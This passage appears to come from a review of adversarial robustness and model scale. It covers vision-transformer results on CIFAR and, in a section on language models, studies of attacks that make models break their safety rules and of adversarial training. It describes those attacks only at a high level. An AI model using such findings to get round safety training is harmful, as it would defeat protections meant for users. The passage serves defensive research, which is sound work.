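In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. This is higher than the best result on the April 2026 leaderboard, which did not include the model. On CIFAR-100, they report 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the top RobustBench entry, from 2023.

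Their experiments also compare longer training with a larger network. Tripling the training length of their smaller transformer raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. The larger transformer, which took about three times as long per step, reached 72.17% with the original training length. Longer training was therefore the better use of the extra computation, but by only 0.35 points. The 74.97% network combined the larger transformer with five times the original training length.

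Wu, Song and colleagues also varied the mix of real and synthetic images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. With only the 50,000 real photographs, the smaller transformer reached 56.9% accuracy under PGD. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 73.8%, and its standard accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The number of parameters cannot explain this 17-point gain in robust accuracy. Some of the gain may reflect robust overfitting on the real photographs, since they always used the final checkpoint.

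*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that the failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, though its tests involve no adversary. The paper suggests that capacity may matter more than training method, but it compares published models, whose data and training methods again vary along with their size.

### Language models

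Results for language models are also mixed, so size alone is not a dependable protection against attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys findings on attempts to make a model break its safety rules. In one set of experiments, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. Another study found no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For one kind of attack, larger models were easier to manipulate.

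The results are more favourable to large models when training includes attacks. Canale reanalysed public data on the adversarial training of text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).

A model ten times as large would then need about four times the computation. If each training example takes ten times as much computation in the larger model, it would train on only about 40% as many examples. Canale's survey also cites evidence that larger models learn more from each adversarial example, but that attackers who increase their own computation improve faster than defenders do. The estimate comes from one author's preprint and one type of task, and the training recipe varied with model size. Canale does not claim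 that it applies to current assistants.

The ratio of samples to parameters also means something different for language models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or about 150 tokens per parameter. By that count it is far from overparameterised. But neighbouring tokens in a text depend on one another, so a trillion tokens contain far fewer than a trillion independent samples. Adversarial training usually comes later and uses far fewer examples, so a model with many pretraining tokens per parameter can still have very few adversarial examples per parameter.

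Interpolation is also harder to define, because the same opening words can have many valid continuations, and a model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorise it. Attacks on text usually have no natural radius either, because an attacker can rewrite a whole request and there is no agreed distance within which its meaning must stay the same. Without a fixed set of permitted changes, neither adversarial risk nor the optimal frontier has a single definition.
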